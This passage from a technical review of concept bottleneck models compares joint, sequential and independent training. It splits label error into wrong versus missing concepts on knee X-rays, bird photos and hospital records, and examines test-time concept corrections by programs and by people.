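
More recent experiments have not reproduced the large advantage of joint training that Koh and colleagues found on CUB. Chen, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Matryoshka Concept Bottleneck Models*, trained standard independent and sequential models and also a model of their own. It ranks the concepts by how much each adds to the ones before it, and has separate label predictors for the first 8, 16, 32 and so on. *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* (2026) includes independent and joint models with hard concepts. The label accuracies on CUB were:

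| Experiment | Independent | Sequential | Joint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Koh and colleagues | 76.0% | 75.7% | 80.1% |
| Chen and colleagues, standard models | 70.4% | 69.9% | – |
| Chen and colleagues, ranked concepts | – | 73.8% | 73.2% |
| *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models*, hard concepts | 64.4% | – | 65.0% |

The independent models alone range from 64.4% to 76.0%, a larger spread than any difference between training schemes within a row. Details such as the image network and the length of training evidently matter more than the scheme, so we can learn almost nothing about the effect of joint training by comparing a sequential model from one paper with a joint model from another.

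The two joint models from 2026 have no clear advantage. With hard concepts, joint training gained 0.6 points over independent training, and concept accuracy was 95.6% for both. Hard concepts are scores rounded to 0 or 1, which removes the small variations that can encode extra information. The small gain fits the idea that much of the joint model's advantage in 2020 came through its raw scores, although the two experiments differ in other ways.

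Chen and colleagues call their sequential version a "zero-leakage protocol" because the label loss never updates g. This removes one cause of leakage, but a frozen g can still leak information through its soft scores. With only the 16 highest-ranked concepts, the sequential version reached 72.1% and the joint version 63.2%. Joint training could in principle find the same g and f as sequential training, so the nine-point gap is probably due more to how the models were optimised than to the information in the concepts.

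Outside bird recognition, *Explainable Visual Anomaly Detection via Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) compares all three schemes on photographs of manufactured products, some of which have defects. Joint training did about as well as independent training and was slightly better at ranking defective products above defect-free ones. The researchers therefore chose joint training, which is sensible if the aim is to detect defects, but the better ranking does not show whether the concepts became more accurate.

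### Why a bottleneck can beat a black box

A black box can use everything in the image, yet on the knee X-rays it did worse than the sequential and joint models. Koh and colleagues' analysis of linear regression offers one explanation. In their setting, each of k concepts is a weighted sum of d input values plus noise with variance σ_C², and the label is a weighted sum of the concepts plus noise with variance σ_Y². The label depends on the input only through the concepts, so the list is complete. Even the best predictor from the input has an error of σ_C² + σ_Y². With n training examples, the black box's excess error above that minimum is

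d(σ_C² + σ_Y²) / (n − d − 1)

The independent model's excess error is at most about

dσ_C² / (n − d − 1) + kσ_Y² / (n − k − 1)

The black box estimates d weights from labels that contain both kinds of noise. The independent model estimates d weights per concept from annotations that contain only concept noise, and uses the noisier labels to estimate only k weights. Dividing the second expression by the first and letting n grow gives the bound on the ratio of excess errors stated earlier. That bound was 0.1 for 1,000 input dimensions, 10 concepts and concept noise a tenth as large as label noise.

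In that case, with a label noise of 1 and 5,000 training examples, the black box has an excess error of about 0.275 and the independent model about 0.027, on top of an unavoidable error of 1.1 for both. With 100,000 examples, these excess errors fall to 0.011 and 0.001. The independent model's excess error is still about one tenth of the black box's, but the difference is too small to matter. If the two noise levels are swapped, so that the annotations are noisier than the labels, the ratio can be as high as 0.91 and the concepts hardly help.

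The comparison somewhat favours the bottleneck, because in the analysis the independent model has two separate datasets of n examples, one for g and one for f, while the black box has only one. Any benefit from sequential training would disappear in this setting as the data grow, because a linear g approaches the conditional mean.

The kind of annotation may help explain why the bottleneck models beat the black box on OAI but not on CUB. The radiologists' scores add details that the grade leaves out, whereas CUB's class-level annotations give no information about a photograph beyond its species label. A model can still learn from these annotations which species share features, and training the black box on the concepts as a side task lowered its error on CUB from 17.5% to 16.2%.

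## How much error comes from wrong concepts and how much from missing ones?

On the knee X-rays, most of the label error disappears when the label predictor f receives annotated concepts. Margeloiu and colleagues trained the three kinds of bottleneck model on OAI, using the same λ as Koh and colleagues and five random starting points for each, and compared them with the concept oracle. With all ten concepts, the root mean square error was 0.44 grade points for the independent model, 0.42 for the sequential and joint models, and 0.16 for the oracle.

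### Splitting the error on the knee X-rays

Squared errors are easier to split into parts than root mean square errors. For a single knee, the independent model's error is

f(ĉ) − y = [f(ĉ) − f(c)] + [f(c) − y]

The first bracket is the change in the predicted grade caused by wrong concept values, and the second is the oracle's error. The mean square of their sum equals their two mean squares plus twice their mean product. The mean product is zero if f(c) is the mean grade of all knees with scores c and the list meets the condition for the bound, which is that the X-ray adds no information about the grade once c is known. The concept-prediction gap is then the mean squared change in the predicted grade when the radiologists' scores replace g's predictions.

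| Model | Root mean square error | Squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.44 | 0.194 |
| Sequential | 0.42 | 0.176 |
| Joint | 0.42 | 0.176 |
| Black box (from Koh and colleagues) | 0.441 | 0.194 |
| Concept oracle | 0.16 | 0.026 |

For the independent model, the concept-prediction gap is 0.168, or 87% of its squared error, and the missing-concept gap is about −0.169. The two gaps cancel almost exactly, so the independent model and the black box do equally well.

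The oracle's squared error of 0.026 is the same as that of a model that is one grade off on 2.6% of knees and exactly right on the rest. For the independent model, the equivalent figure is 19% of knees. Since squared error can't fall below zero, adding concepts could lower the oracle's error by at most 0.026. A longer list of concepts would therefore help little when the concept values are correct.

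A longer list can even harm a model that has to predict the values. Koh and colleagues initially included the eight rare findings, such as cysts, that they later dropped. These lowered the accuracy of the predicted grades because the training set had too few examples for g to learn them.

### How much could a better concept predictor recover?

The 87% is not an estimate of what a better g could achieve, because part of the gap may be impossible to remove. Sequential training recovers 0.017 of the 0.168 by adapting f to g's mistakes. None of the models trained on these X-rays recovers the remaining 0.151, and the black box, which does not have to use the concepts, does no better. These results do not rule out that an ideal g could recover some of it.

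More training data of the same kind would probably not close much of the gap. In Koh and colleagues' experiments, a sequential model trained on a quarter of the data roughly matched the black box's error of 0.441, and one trained on all the data had an error of 0.418. Quadrupling the data lowered the squared error by about 0.02. At that rate, closing the rest of the gap would take more than seven more quadruplings, and the gains from more data usually shrink.

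Radiologists also disagree about X-rays. Koh and colleagues point out that networks similar to theirs agree with the consensus grade about as well as individual radiologists do. If a second radiologist scored the ten findings in the test X-rays, f's error on those scores would be a more realistic target for g. If that error were near 0.4, g would have almost no room to improve, and if it were near 0.16, g would have a lot.

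Radiologists use the findings to decide the grade, so the recorded scores and grades can reflect the same judgement, which a second reader would not know. When a faint shadow might be a bone spur, a reader who counts it will tend to record both a higher spur score and a higher grade. The oracle receives that spur score as an input, while g has to predict it from the X-ray. The oracle's error of 0.16 therefore measures how consistently the recorded grades follow from the recorded findings, not how well anyone could grade the X-rays.

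The annotation protocol strengthens this effect. For participants whose knees never reached grade 2, eight of the ten concepts are zero by default, and the label is always 0. Eight zeros therefore strongly predict the label, and for these participants the zeros result from the grades themselves. Skirzyński and colleagues accordingly list OAI among the datasets with missing annotations.

The default also depends on both knees and every visit. Suppose two people have the same faint spur on the right knee at their first visit. If one person's left knee reaches grade 2 four years later, the project scores that person's spur, while the other person's counts as zero. No g can distinguish these two cases using one X-ray. The readers also compared visits to settle disagreements about whether the joint space had changed, whereas the model's input comes from a single visit.

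The X-rays with default zeros probably also lower the oracle's average error. If they made up half of the test set and the oracle made no errors on them, its squared error on the other half would be 0.051, the square root of which is 0.23 grade points. Recalculating all the errors for only the participants whose findings were scored would show how much of the oracle's advantage comes from the protocol.

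### One concept at a time

Margeloiu and colleagues also trained each kind of model with a single concept, for each of the ten concepts in turn. These are the root mean square errors:

| Concept | Concept oracle | Independent | Sequential | Joint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.62 | 0.58 | 0.56 | 0.49 |
| 2 | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.56 | 0.46 |
| 3 | 0.59 | 0.65 | 0.59 | 0.46 |
| 4 | 0.59 | 0.58 | 0.57 | 0.48 |
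| 5 | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.59 | 0.47 |
| 6 | 0.70 | 0.65 | 0.61 | 0.50 |
| 7 | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.76 | 0.47 |
| 8 | 0.78 | 0.79 | 0.75 | 0.45 |
| 9 | 0.72 | 0.68 | 0.67 | 0.48 |
| 10 | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.75 | 0.44 |
| All ten | 0.16 | 0.44 | 0.42 | 0.42 |

With only one concept, the missing-concept gap in squared error is between 0.15 and 0.45, compared with −0.17 with all ten. The independent model's concept-prediction gap shrinks to between −0.07 and 0.07. Removing nine concepts therefore changes the diagnosis from wrong concept values to missing concepts, as it should.

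With one concept, the joint model's error rises only from 0.42 to at most 0.50, because its one predicted value carries information about the grade that the annotated concept lacks. Even the sequential model, whose g is trained without the grade, does at least as well as the oracle in all ten cases. For both models, the concept-prediction gap with one concept is zero or negative and does not measure how well g predicts that concept.

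The worst single concepts leave the oracle with a squared error of 0.64. A model that always predicted the mean grade would have a squared error equal to the variance of the grades, so that variance must be at least about 0.64. The ten annotated concepts together therefore explain at least 96% of the variance, while the black box could explain as little as 70%.

In the same paper, Margeloiu and colleagues also compared how much each concept matters for each bird species in CUB across the oracle, the sequential model and the joint model. They measured importance with integrated gradients, a method that assigns each input a share of the credit for a prediction. The importance scores of the oracle and the sequential model had 47% of their variance in common, compared with 24% for the oracle and the joint model and 7% for the sequential and joint models. The researchers concluded that f uses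 predicted concepts as proxies for other information about the species.

That is plausible for the joint model, but the scores alone are weak evidence. Eight yes-or-no concepts would be enough to tell 200 species apart, and the models have 112, so many different weightings could work equally well. Comparing two oracles trained from different random starting points would show how much disagreement to expect by chance.

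### Why the order of the corrections matters

A developer can improve a model by correcting its concept values or by extending its concept list, and how much one change helps can depend on whether the other has already been made. In the four-class example, the short list has one bit and the full list has both. For the knees, the short list is a single concept, with results averaged over the ten concepts. The knee figures are squared errors of the oracle and the independent model. For the robots, the flawed list of twelve concepts replaces the short list.

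| | Short list, predicted | Short list, annotated | Full list, predicted | Full list, annotated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four classes (accuracy) | 45% | 50% | 81% | 100% |
| Robots (accuracy) | 77.6% | 85.7% | 84.5% | 92.0% |
| Knees (squared error) | 0.47 | 0.48 | 0.19 | 0.03 |

In the four-class example, accuracy rises by 55 points from the first column to the last. If the first bit is corrected before the missing bit is added, the correction accounts for 5 points and the missing bit for 50. In the reverse order, the correction accounts for 19 points and the missing bit for 36. Both splits are right, and they differ because correcting the first bit adds little accuracy while f still lacks the second.

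The same thing happens on the knee X-rays. When a list has only one concept, correcting it does not help on average, whereas correcting all ten concepts on a longer list lowers the squared error by 0.168. Someone who tested corrections only on a very short list would conclude that g was good enough.

For the robots, the order makes little difference. Correcting the values first gives 8.1 points for wrong values and 6.3 for the flawed list, and the other order gives 7.5 and 6.9. Skirzyński and colleagues also report that, with every value corrected, the model was right on 91% of the robots with unfamiliar feet and 93% of the others when it used the seven-concept list, compared with 77% and 92% when it used the flawed list. Since 40% of the robots had unfamiliar feet, these differences add up to 0.4 × 14 + 0.6 × 1 = 6.2 points, so almost all of the 6.3-point loss comes from the missing distinction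 between pointed and flat feet.

### Changing only the concept predictor

Havasi and colleagues designed experiments that change one cause of error at a time. They began with complete concept lists and varied g. One dataset was CUB with class-level concepts. The other came from MIMIC-III, a collection of hospital records, and had 796,250 time steps from 17,289 patients. Its label is an early warning score from 0 to 15 that adds up points for abnormal vital signs. For example, severe hypotension (very low blood pressure) adds three points and a mild fever adds one. The 22 concepts are conditions like these, which the researchers derived from the vital signs.

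Their hard bottleneck model predicts each concept separately. It draws 200 random sets of concept values from the predicted probabilities, computes the label probabilities for each set, and averages them. The autoregressive version does the same but uses the earlier concepts to predict each later one.

The difference matters when concepts exclude one another. Suppose that an animal in a blurred photograph has fur with a probability of 40%, scales with a probability of 30%, and neither with a probability of 30%. The best guess is a furry animal. A model that treats the two concepts separately multiplies their probabilities:

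| Combination | True probability | Product of separate probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Fur only | 40% | 0.4 × 0.7 = 28% |
| Scales only | 30% | 0.6 × 0.3 = 18% |
| Neither | 30% | 0.6 × 0.7 = 42% |
| Both | 0% | 0.4 × 0.3 = 12% |

This model would choose an animal with neither and be right 30% of the time instead of 40%. Its probability for each concept is correct, so the extra error comes entirely from how it combines them.

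The concept columns below give the share of test examples with every concept right:

| Model | Warning score: concepts | Warning score: label | CUB: concepts | CUB: label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent, soft | 38.7% | 45.9% | 48.1% | 72.8% |
| Joint, soft, λ = 1 | 38.7% | 48.0% | 47.7% | 75.4% |
| Joint, soft, λ = 0.01 | 32.1% | 47.9% | 0.1% | 82.1% |
| Hard | 38.7% | 46.6% | 68.0% | 79.5% |
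| Hard, autoregressive | 41.0% | 48.5% | 81.4% | 81.7% |

The annotated concepts should determine the warning score, so a perfect f would score 100% on them. The autoregressive g raised label accuracy by 1.9 points, which is less than 4% of the hard model's 53.4-point gap. All the models in the table score between 45.9% and 48.5%, even those that can pass on extra information. The 13 input features evidently leave the vital signs very uncertain, and most of the gap probably can't be removed.

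On CUB, a perfect f would also score 100%, because each species has its own description. The autoregressive g reduced the gap from 20.5 to 18.3 points. Some of the remaining gap cannot be removed, but at most about 16 points, because Koh and colleagues' black-box model with concepts as a side task classified 83.8% of the photographs correctly.

The share of photographs with every concept right rose much more, by 13.4 points. The hard model named the right species with at least one concept wrong in at least 11.5% of the photographs (79.5% minus 68.0%). Most of the gain in concept accuracy therefore probably came from photographs where the hard model already had the right species. The autoregressive g made the concept values consistent with that species, which matters to someone who reads them but does little to improve the label.

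Comparing the soft and hard models in this table is less informative because, on CUB, they differ in more than the form of their concepts. The soft models have a linear f, while the hard ones have a two-layer network.

### Changing only the concept list

In the second set of experiments, Havasi and colleagues kept the autoregressive g and withheld groups of concepts during training. For the warning score, they made one group for each of the five vital signs. For CUB, each group held related attributes, such as all the wing colours. They also trained models with a side channel of unnamed binary concepts, 20 for the warning score and 100 for CUB.

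These models matched the label accuracy of a soft joint model with the same concepts when they inferred the unnamed values from the input. Inferring those values from the named concepts alone, which excludes any additional information, gave the same accuracy as having no side channel. The difference between the two accuracies is therefore the accuracy lost to missing concepts, measured within a single model.

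This difference differs from the missing-concept gap. In the four-class example with one bit on the list, an ideal side channel would raise accuracy by 36 points, from 45% to 81%, whereas the missing-concept gap is 31 points. With both bits on the list, the side channel adds nothing, whereas the gap is −19 points. Annotated values can contain information that the image lacks, which affects the oracle but cancels out when both predictions come from the image. The side-channel comparison is therefore the better guide to whether a longer list would help a model that has to predict its own concepts.

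On both datasets, Havasi and colleagues' completeness score rose towards 1 as they added concept groups, and on CUB it reached 1 before accuracy on annotated concepts had peaked. Past that point, each new group raises accuracy on annotated concepts without helping the model that predicts concepts from the image, so the concept-prediction gap grows even though g has not become worse.

The proposed explanation, that parts of the bird are hidden, cannot fully explain the result. If belly colour helps the oracle separate two species, it must also help in photographs where the belly is visible, and those images contain information that the shorter list lacks. True completeness should therefore still be slightly below 1. Either the remaining information was too slight to register in the estimate, or the side channel failed to learn it.

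A side channel can also fail when the missing information takes a new form at test time. Skirzyński and colleagues tested concept embedding models, which pass f a learned vector for each concept instead of a single number, on the robots with the flawed list. Before any correction, such a model reached 85.8%, compared with 77.6% for the standard bottleneck and 88% for the black box, so the vectors closed most of the gap to the black box. But even with every concept corrected, the model reached only 87.6%, while a standard bottleneck with the seven-concept list reached 92.0%.

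The vectors did contain the missing foot shape. A small classifier trained on the vectors of robots with unfamiliar feet could tell pointed feet from flat ones with 99% accuracy. A classifier trained on robots with familiar feet was between 30% and 90% accurate on the unfamiliar ones. An f trained only on familiar feet has the same difficulty, whereas a person who corrects a concept called "pointed foot" does not.

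### Datasets with a known ceiling

If researchers write the rule that connects concepts to labels, they know the oracle's score in advance. In *Concise and Logically Consistent Conformal Sets for Neuro-Symbolic Concept-Based Models*, Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues (2026) study models in which f is a fixed logical rule, so errors cannot come from a badly trained f.

The attribute list for CIFAR-10 and RIVAL-10, two image datasets with the same ten classes, is deliberately incomplete. It has seven attributes: animal, wings, metallic, wheels, hairy, horns and snout. Cars and trucks have the same relevant attributes, as do dogs and horses. Given correct attributes, the rule identifies the other six classes and has to guess within each pair. If all the classes are equally common, the accuracy ceiling is 0.6 × 100% + 0.4 × 50% = 80%.

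Two of their other datasets have complete lists. For the chest X-rays, the label is the number of findings present out of four (fracture, collapsed lung, opacity, and nodule or mass). For the restaurant reviews, it is the most common value among five ratings, with a rule for ties. The results below are for DeepProbLog, a system that adds up the probabilities of all concept combinations that lead to each label:

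| Dataset | Ceiling with annotated concepts | Label accuracy with predicted concepts | Every concept right |
|---|---|---|---|
| RIVAL-10 | 80% | 80% | 43% |
| Chest X-rays | 100% | 72% | 47% |
| Restaurant reviews | 100% | 58% | 18% |

On RIVAL-10, the concept-prediction gap is about zero, although more than half of the images have at least one wrong concept. The rule for an aeroplane needs only "metallic", "wings" and "not an animal", so a wrong value for "snout" doesn't change the label. The missing distinctions within the two pairs explain essentially all of the label error. On the chest X-rays, wrong concept values explain all 28 points, and there would be more label errors if some wrong values did not cancel out. For example, a missed fracture and a false nodule together leave the count unchanged.

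The 80% ceiling applies only to models that must give a single answer. Bortolotti and colleagues use conformal prediction, which returns a set of labels that contains the right one with a chosen minimum probability. On RIVAL-10, sets with an average of 1.2 labels contained the right one 89% of the time. But with their settings, the incomplete concept list lowers the guaranteed minimum from 80% to 0.9 × 0.8 − 0.1 = 62%.

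By contrast, Skirzyński and colleagues kept the concept list complete and made the concepts harder to read. Their model judges whether a filled-in Sudoku board is valid using 27 concepts, one for each row, column and block, all of which must hold. If mistakes were independent, an error rate of 1% per concept would produce at least one mistake on about 24% of boards, and a rate of 2.6% would do so on about half. The measured share of boards with a mistake rose from a quarter to more than half when the researchers reduced the images from 50 to 10 pixels per cell.

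The model could pass uncertain boards to a person, and had to be right on 99% of those it labelled. It labelled 79.8% of the boards by itself at 50 pixels and 58.8% at 10 pixels. When a person checked every concept on the boards it had passed on, the share it could label rose to 88.5% at both resolutions. Wrong concept values thus explain the entire 21-point difference between the two resolutions. The model still would not label the other 11.5% of boards. The 27 correct values determine whether a board is valid, so this remaining uncertainty comes from f, which was often unsure about boards that broke only a few of the rules.

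## What does correcting concepts at test time measure?

An intervention curve plots a trained model's label error against the number of predicted concepts that a researcher has replaced with annotated ones. The model's weights stay fixed throughout. If S is the set of corrected concepts, the label predictor f receives annotated values for S and predicted values for all the others:

ŷ = f(c_S, ĉ_not S)

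The curve starts at the model's ordinary label error and ends where every concept value is annotated. At that end, an independent model is the concept oracle, so the total drop along its curve is the concept-prediction gap. A sequential or joint model ends as a fully intervened model, which may do worse than the oracle because its f was not trained on annotated values. In the earlier regression example, where g added noise to the only concept, the independent model's squared error falls from 0.25 to 0 and the sequential model's from 0.20 to 0.04. The sequential model's drop of 0.16 therefore understates its concept-prediction gap of 0.20.

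Points between the ends show what a person could achieve by checking only some of the concepts. Skirzyński and colleagues express this limit as a budget b, where S can contain at most b concepts but may differ from one input to the next. Unlike the two ends, these points depend on which concepts the researcher corrects first.

### Corrections on knee X-rays and birds

For the knee X-rays, Koh and colleagues ranked the ten concepts by how much correcting each one alone improved the predicted grades on the validation data. They then corrected concepts in this order on every test X-ray. Correcting two concepts lowered the root mean square error from above 0.4 to about 0.3. For an independent model that starts at 0.44 and ends at the oracle's 0.16, the squared error would fall from 0.194 to 0.09, closing about 60% of the concept-prediction gap.

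After correction, the independent model had the lowest error of the three kinds, and the joint model with λ = 0.01 did slightly worse than before. Koh and colleagues note that this joint model's predicted concepts matched the radiologists' scores less closely, so its f had probably learned to use the ten numbers in some other way.

As noted earlier, correction helped less when f was a single linear layer. Arithmetic may partly explain this. Suppose a linear f misses some of the pattern by which radiologists combine findings into a grade, and this adds 0.02 to the squared error at both ends of the curve. The root mean square error would rise from 0.44 to 0.46 at the left end, about as much as it varies between random seeds, and from 0.16 to 0.21 at the right end, which is much easier to see.

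The 112 concepts in CUB belong to 28 groups, such as all the wing colours. Koh and colleagues corrected a whole group at a time, because they assumed a person would name the colour instead of answering a yes-or-no question about each one. They chose the groups in random order because they had no validation photographs left to find a better order. Accuracy improved substantially, but only after they had corrected several groups.

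In the sequential and joint models for CUB, f takes raw scores as input, and an annotation of 0 or 1 has no obvious raw score. Koh and colleagues used the 95th percentile of the concept's scores in the training data for "present" and the 5th percentile for "absent". This is a weak correction for rare concepts. If only ten of the 200 species have a concept, it is present in about 5% of the photographs, so the 95th percentile lies near the border between the scores of birds that have it and those of birds that don't. Koh and colleagues suspected that the percentiles partly explained why correction helped these models less than the independent one. The joint model whose f received probabilities responded better to corrections, although it started from a higher label error.

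Koh and colleagues describe correcting only visible concepts in the main text of their paper, but according to the appendix, they set every hidden concept in a corrected group to zero, whatever the species description said. Shin and colleagues tested this on photographs for which g had predicted every concept correctly. Correcting those concepts should change nothing, but setting the hidden ones to zero raised the label error to more than seven times its starting value. For example, a black tern whose wings are out of view loses the concept "black wings", and f then receives a description that fits some other bird. Under this practice, even an independent model does not end up as the concept oracle.

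### Noisy images and missing concepts

Shin and colleagues generated synthetic data to find out what affects how quickly label error falls as concepts are corrected. When they added a moderate amount of noise to the inputs, correcting two concepts halved the label error. With four times the noise variance, halving it took 17 corrections. The noisier data also had a higher starting error, so halving it was a larger absolute reduction.

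Hiding necessary concepts from the model instead raised the error that remained after every available correction. With half of them hidden, about 13% of labels were still wrong, while with none hidden the error fell to zero. Letting examples of the same class have different concept values raised the error both before any correction and after all of them.

The real datasets differ in the same way. Correcting every concept reduced the label error to 0% on CUB, as expected when each species has its own description, but left it at around 29% on SkinCon, a collection of skin photographs with clinical concepts such as "plaque" and "scale". On SkinCon, correction even made the sequential and joint models worse, whichever concepts Shin and colleagues corrected first. They suspected that the concept list was too limited and that the uncorrected predictions carried extra information about the label.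 The independent model's error with every concept corrected is a better guide to what the list lacks, because its label predictor f was trained on annotated values.

### When a correct value breaks a right answer

Suppose the label is 1 when exactly one of two bits is 1, and f computes this rule. The true bits are 1 and 0, so the label is 1. If g predicts 0 and 1, both bits are wrong but f still outputs the right label. Correcting the first bit gives 1 and 1, which makes the output wrong, and then correcting the second bit makes it right again. In the reverse order, correcting the second bit makes the output wrong and correcting the first makes it right again. Averaged over both orders, each correction has zero effect, even though both predicted bits were wrong.

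What happens to the whole curve depends on how the mistakes coincide. In all three cases below, g gets each bit wrong on 10% of images, and the table gives the label accuracy:

| Mistakes in the two bits | None corrected | One corrected | Both corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never on the same image | 80% | 90% | 100% |
| Independent | 82% | 90% | 100% |
| Always on the same images | 100% | 90% | 100% |

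In the last row, the concept-prediction gap is zero although a tenth of the images have two wrong concepts. Someone who tested only one correction would conclude that correct values harm the model.

*Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* reports dips of this kind on real data. When the researchers corrected one concept group after another, the accuracy of soft joint models fell in the middle of the sequence, while models with a penalty on extra information improved steadily. The researchers attribute the dips to leakage, and the contrast with the penalised models supports this explanation. But a dip alone does not show leakage, since the two-bit example has a dip without leakage.

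The underlying problem is that the input to f doesn't indicate which values are certain. If mistakes always come in pairs, a person who learns that the first bit was wrong can infer that the second is wrong too. An ordinary f can't make this inference because its input includes the new value but not whether someone changed it.

### Choosing which concepts to correct

An expert's time is expensive, so Shin and colleagues compared rules for picking the next concept. In the last column, k is the number of concepts:

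| Rule | Concept corrected first | Passes through f |
|---|---|---|
| Random | Any | 1 |
| Uncertainty | The one whose probability is closest to 0.5 | 1 |
| Contribution | The one that contributes most to the label scores | 3 |
| Expected change | The one whose correct value should change the label probabilities most | 2k + 2 |
| Expected certainty | The one whose correct value should make the label most certain | 2k + 2 |
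| Largest mistake | The one furthest from its annotated value | 1 |

The expected-change rule tries both answers to each question and weights them by the predicted probability:

score = (1 − ĉᵢ) D(ŷ if cᵢ = 0, ŷ now) + ĉᵢ D(ŷ if cᵢ = 1, ŷ now)

Here D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much two sets of probabilities differ. With 112 concepts the rule takes 226 passes through f, but this computation is a small burden compared with asking an expert. The largest-mistake rule did exceptionally well, but it serves only as a reference because it needs the annotations to decide which ones to request.

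On CUB, the uncertainty rule halved the label error after 12 corrections, whereas random choice needed 43. When Shin and colleagues corrected whole groups of concepts, the uncertainty rule needed 7 of the 28 groups and random choice needed 11, so the rule's advantage shrank from about 3.6 times to 1.6. Counting single concepts therefore overstates that advantage if, in practice, a person would name a bird's wing colour in one answer. Shin and colleagues also found that sharing a budget of corrections across a batch of photographs worked better than giving every photograph the same number, since easy photographs need few corrections.

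The best rule varies with the data and the model. The expected-change rule did best on SkinCon, by a smaller margin, and under sequential or joint training the expected-certainty rule did worse than random choice. Hard concepts started with a higher label error than soft ones, but the gap closed much faster under rules such as uncertainty than under random choice, perhaps because rounding loses the most information for concepts near 0.5, which the uncertainty rule replaces first.

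Chauhan, Tiwari and colleagues (2022), in *Interactive Concept Bottleneck Models*, score each concept by a weighted sum of the uncertainty of its prediction, its influence on the label, and the cost of asking a person about it, with weights tuned on validation data. Besides CUB and the knee X-rays, they tested the method on CheXpert, a set of chest X-rays with 13 concepts and a label for whether the image is normal. Domain experts helped them assign costs to the CheXpert concepts. The costs were 1, 3 or 10 because anyone can see a support device on an X-ray, but some findings need a radiologist. Taking these costs into account improved performance for the same total cost.

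Their method did better than random choice on all three datasets, and better than a fixed order they had optimised on validation data. The gain from five questions is 5–10% over competing methods in the abstract, but 20–25% over any fixed order in the results section. These figures are hard to reconcile, because the fixed order is one of the competing methods.

As written, the measure of influence has a weakness: changes in opposite directions cancel, because it is the absolute difference between the label's current probability and its average probability after the answer. If "yes" would raise the probability from 50% to 90%, "no" would lower it to 10%, and both answers are equally likely, the influence is zero even though the answer would almost settle the label. Shin and colleagues' expected-change rule avoids this by measuring the size of each change before averaging. Chauhan and colleagues'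 uncertainty term would still rank such a concept highly, which may be one reason combining it with influence beat either term alone on CUB.

Chauhan and colleagues also estimated a ceiling by using the true label of each test example to choose the most helpful next correction. This ceiling was well above their own method, so better selection rules could still reduce the number of questions. Even with the true label guiding the choice, some corrections lowered accuracy. They write that more information should never do harm, and attribute the drops to an imperfect search and too few training examples of rare concepts. The two-bit example shows that a correction can also lower accuracy when f is perfectly trained, because f was built for complete lists of correct values, not for mixtures of corrected and predicted ones.

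### Training for corrections and passing them on

One remedy is to include such mixtures in training. An early method corrected random concepts during training but penalised a wrong label equally however many concepts had been corrected. *Learning to Receive Help* (2023) points out that such a penalty does not encourage more accurate predictions after more corrections. Its method trains the model together with a rule for choosing which concepts to correct. It simulates a series of corrections during training and penalises a wrong label more heavily after a longer series.

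*Post-hoc Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) also corrects random concepts during training, but its model represents how concepts vary together, so each correction changes the distribution of all the concepts. The procedure then draws complete sets of binary concept values from the new distribution and averages f's label predictions for them.

Passing a correction on to other concepts matters because most standard models treat concepts separately. In the earlier blurred-animal example, the probabilities were 40% for fur only, 30% for scales only and 30% for neither. If a person reports no fur, the probability of scales should rise from 30% to 50%, but a standard model leaves it at 30%. In the two-bit example with paired mistakes, updating the second bit after correcting the first would restore the right label immediately.

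Several methods use corrected concepts to estimate the remaining ones. *Energy-Based Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) computes the joint probability of the label and the remaining concepts given the corrected ones. *Improving Intervention Efficacy via Concept Realignment in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) trains an additional model to revise the uncorrected values after each correction. *Understanding Inter-Concept Relationships in Concept-Based Models* (2024) fills in the uncorrected values using the similarity between concepts.

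These methods can make the curve steeper but can't move its right end, where every concept has been corrected and no values remain to update. A steep curve may therefore reflect better use of each correction, whose benefit includes what it reveals about the other concepts.

Training for corrections does not guarantee that a model will match the oracle. *Residual Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) combines both remedies with an extra path that bypasses the named concepts. On CUB, with an incomplete concept list, the model's accuracy rose above 90% once every listed concept was correct. On the animal photographs of AwA2, with the complete list, the fully corrected model remained below the reference score for annotated concepts. Neither result measures the concept list alone, because the extra path still supplies information from the image after every named value has been corrected.

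### Corrections by people

Almost all intervention curves come from a program that copies annotations. Koh and colleagues called their CUB results optimistic for this reason. They suggested that a radiologist working with the knee model might do better than either alone, but they did not test this with people.

Replacing a prediction helps only if the person is more likely to be right than the model. On CUB, the crowdworkers' original marks match the class-level values in only about 82% of cases, whereas g's predictions match those values in about 97%. Measured against the class-level values, a typical crowdworker who overwrote all 112 predictions would raise the concept error from 3% to 18%. A person who changed only the predictions they were sure were wrong might still help.

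Collins, Raman and colleagues (2023), in *Human Uncertainty in Concept-Based AI Systems*, studied what happens when correctors are unsure of the concept values. In one of their datasets, UMNIST, the inputs are images of handwritten digits and the label is their sum. The researchers varied the uncertainty of the corrections from 0 (fully certain) to 1 (random values). Models trained on concept values without uncertainty benefited much less from corrections that were even slightly uncertain, and concept embedding models did especially badly at 0.6. Training with uncertain concept values made the models more robust, but too much uncertainty in training was harmful.

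Part of the loss comes from overwriting the model's evidence. Suppose g gives a bone spur a probability of 90%, and a radiologist who looks at different features of the X-ray gives it 60%. If the two judgements are independent and half of the knees have spurs, the combined odds are 9 × 1.5 = 13.5 to 1, or 93%. The usual procedure replaces 90% with 60%, so f's prediction becomes less certain even though the radiologist also judged a spur more likely than not.

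People don't normally state probabilities. The crowdworkers who annotated CUB could mark an answer as "guessing", "probably" or "definitely", and Collins and colleagues found that accuracy after correction depended on how they turned these words into numbers. They therefore collected new annotations, CUB-S, in which people gave probabilities for the possible values of each attribute. *Deferring Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) instead trains the model to decide when to leave a concept to a fallible expert.

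Furby, Cunnington and colleagues (2025) let people make the corrections themselves in *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration*. In one study, 12 doctors and trainees with expertise in dermatology each judged ten skin photographs, seven of which the model classified correctly. In the other, 104 people played blackjack with advice from a model whose concepts included the total value of the player's cards. Half of the players could change the concept values with sliders.

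| | Dermatology | Blackjack |
|---|---|---|
| People who changed a concept | 7 of 12 | 23 of 52 |
| Changes to concepts | 93 | 243 |
| Classed as error corrections | 48 | 83 |
| Changed the model's label | 14 | 29 |

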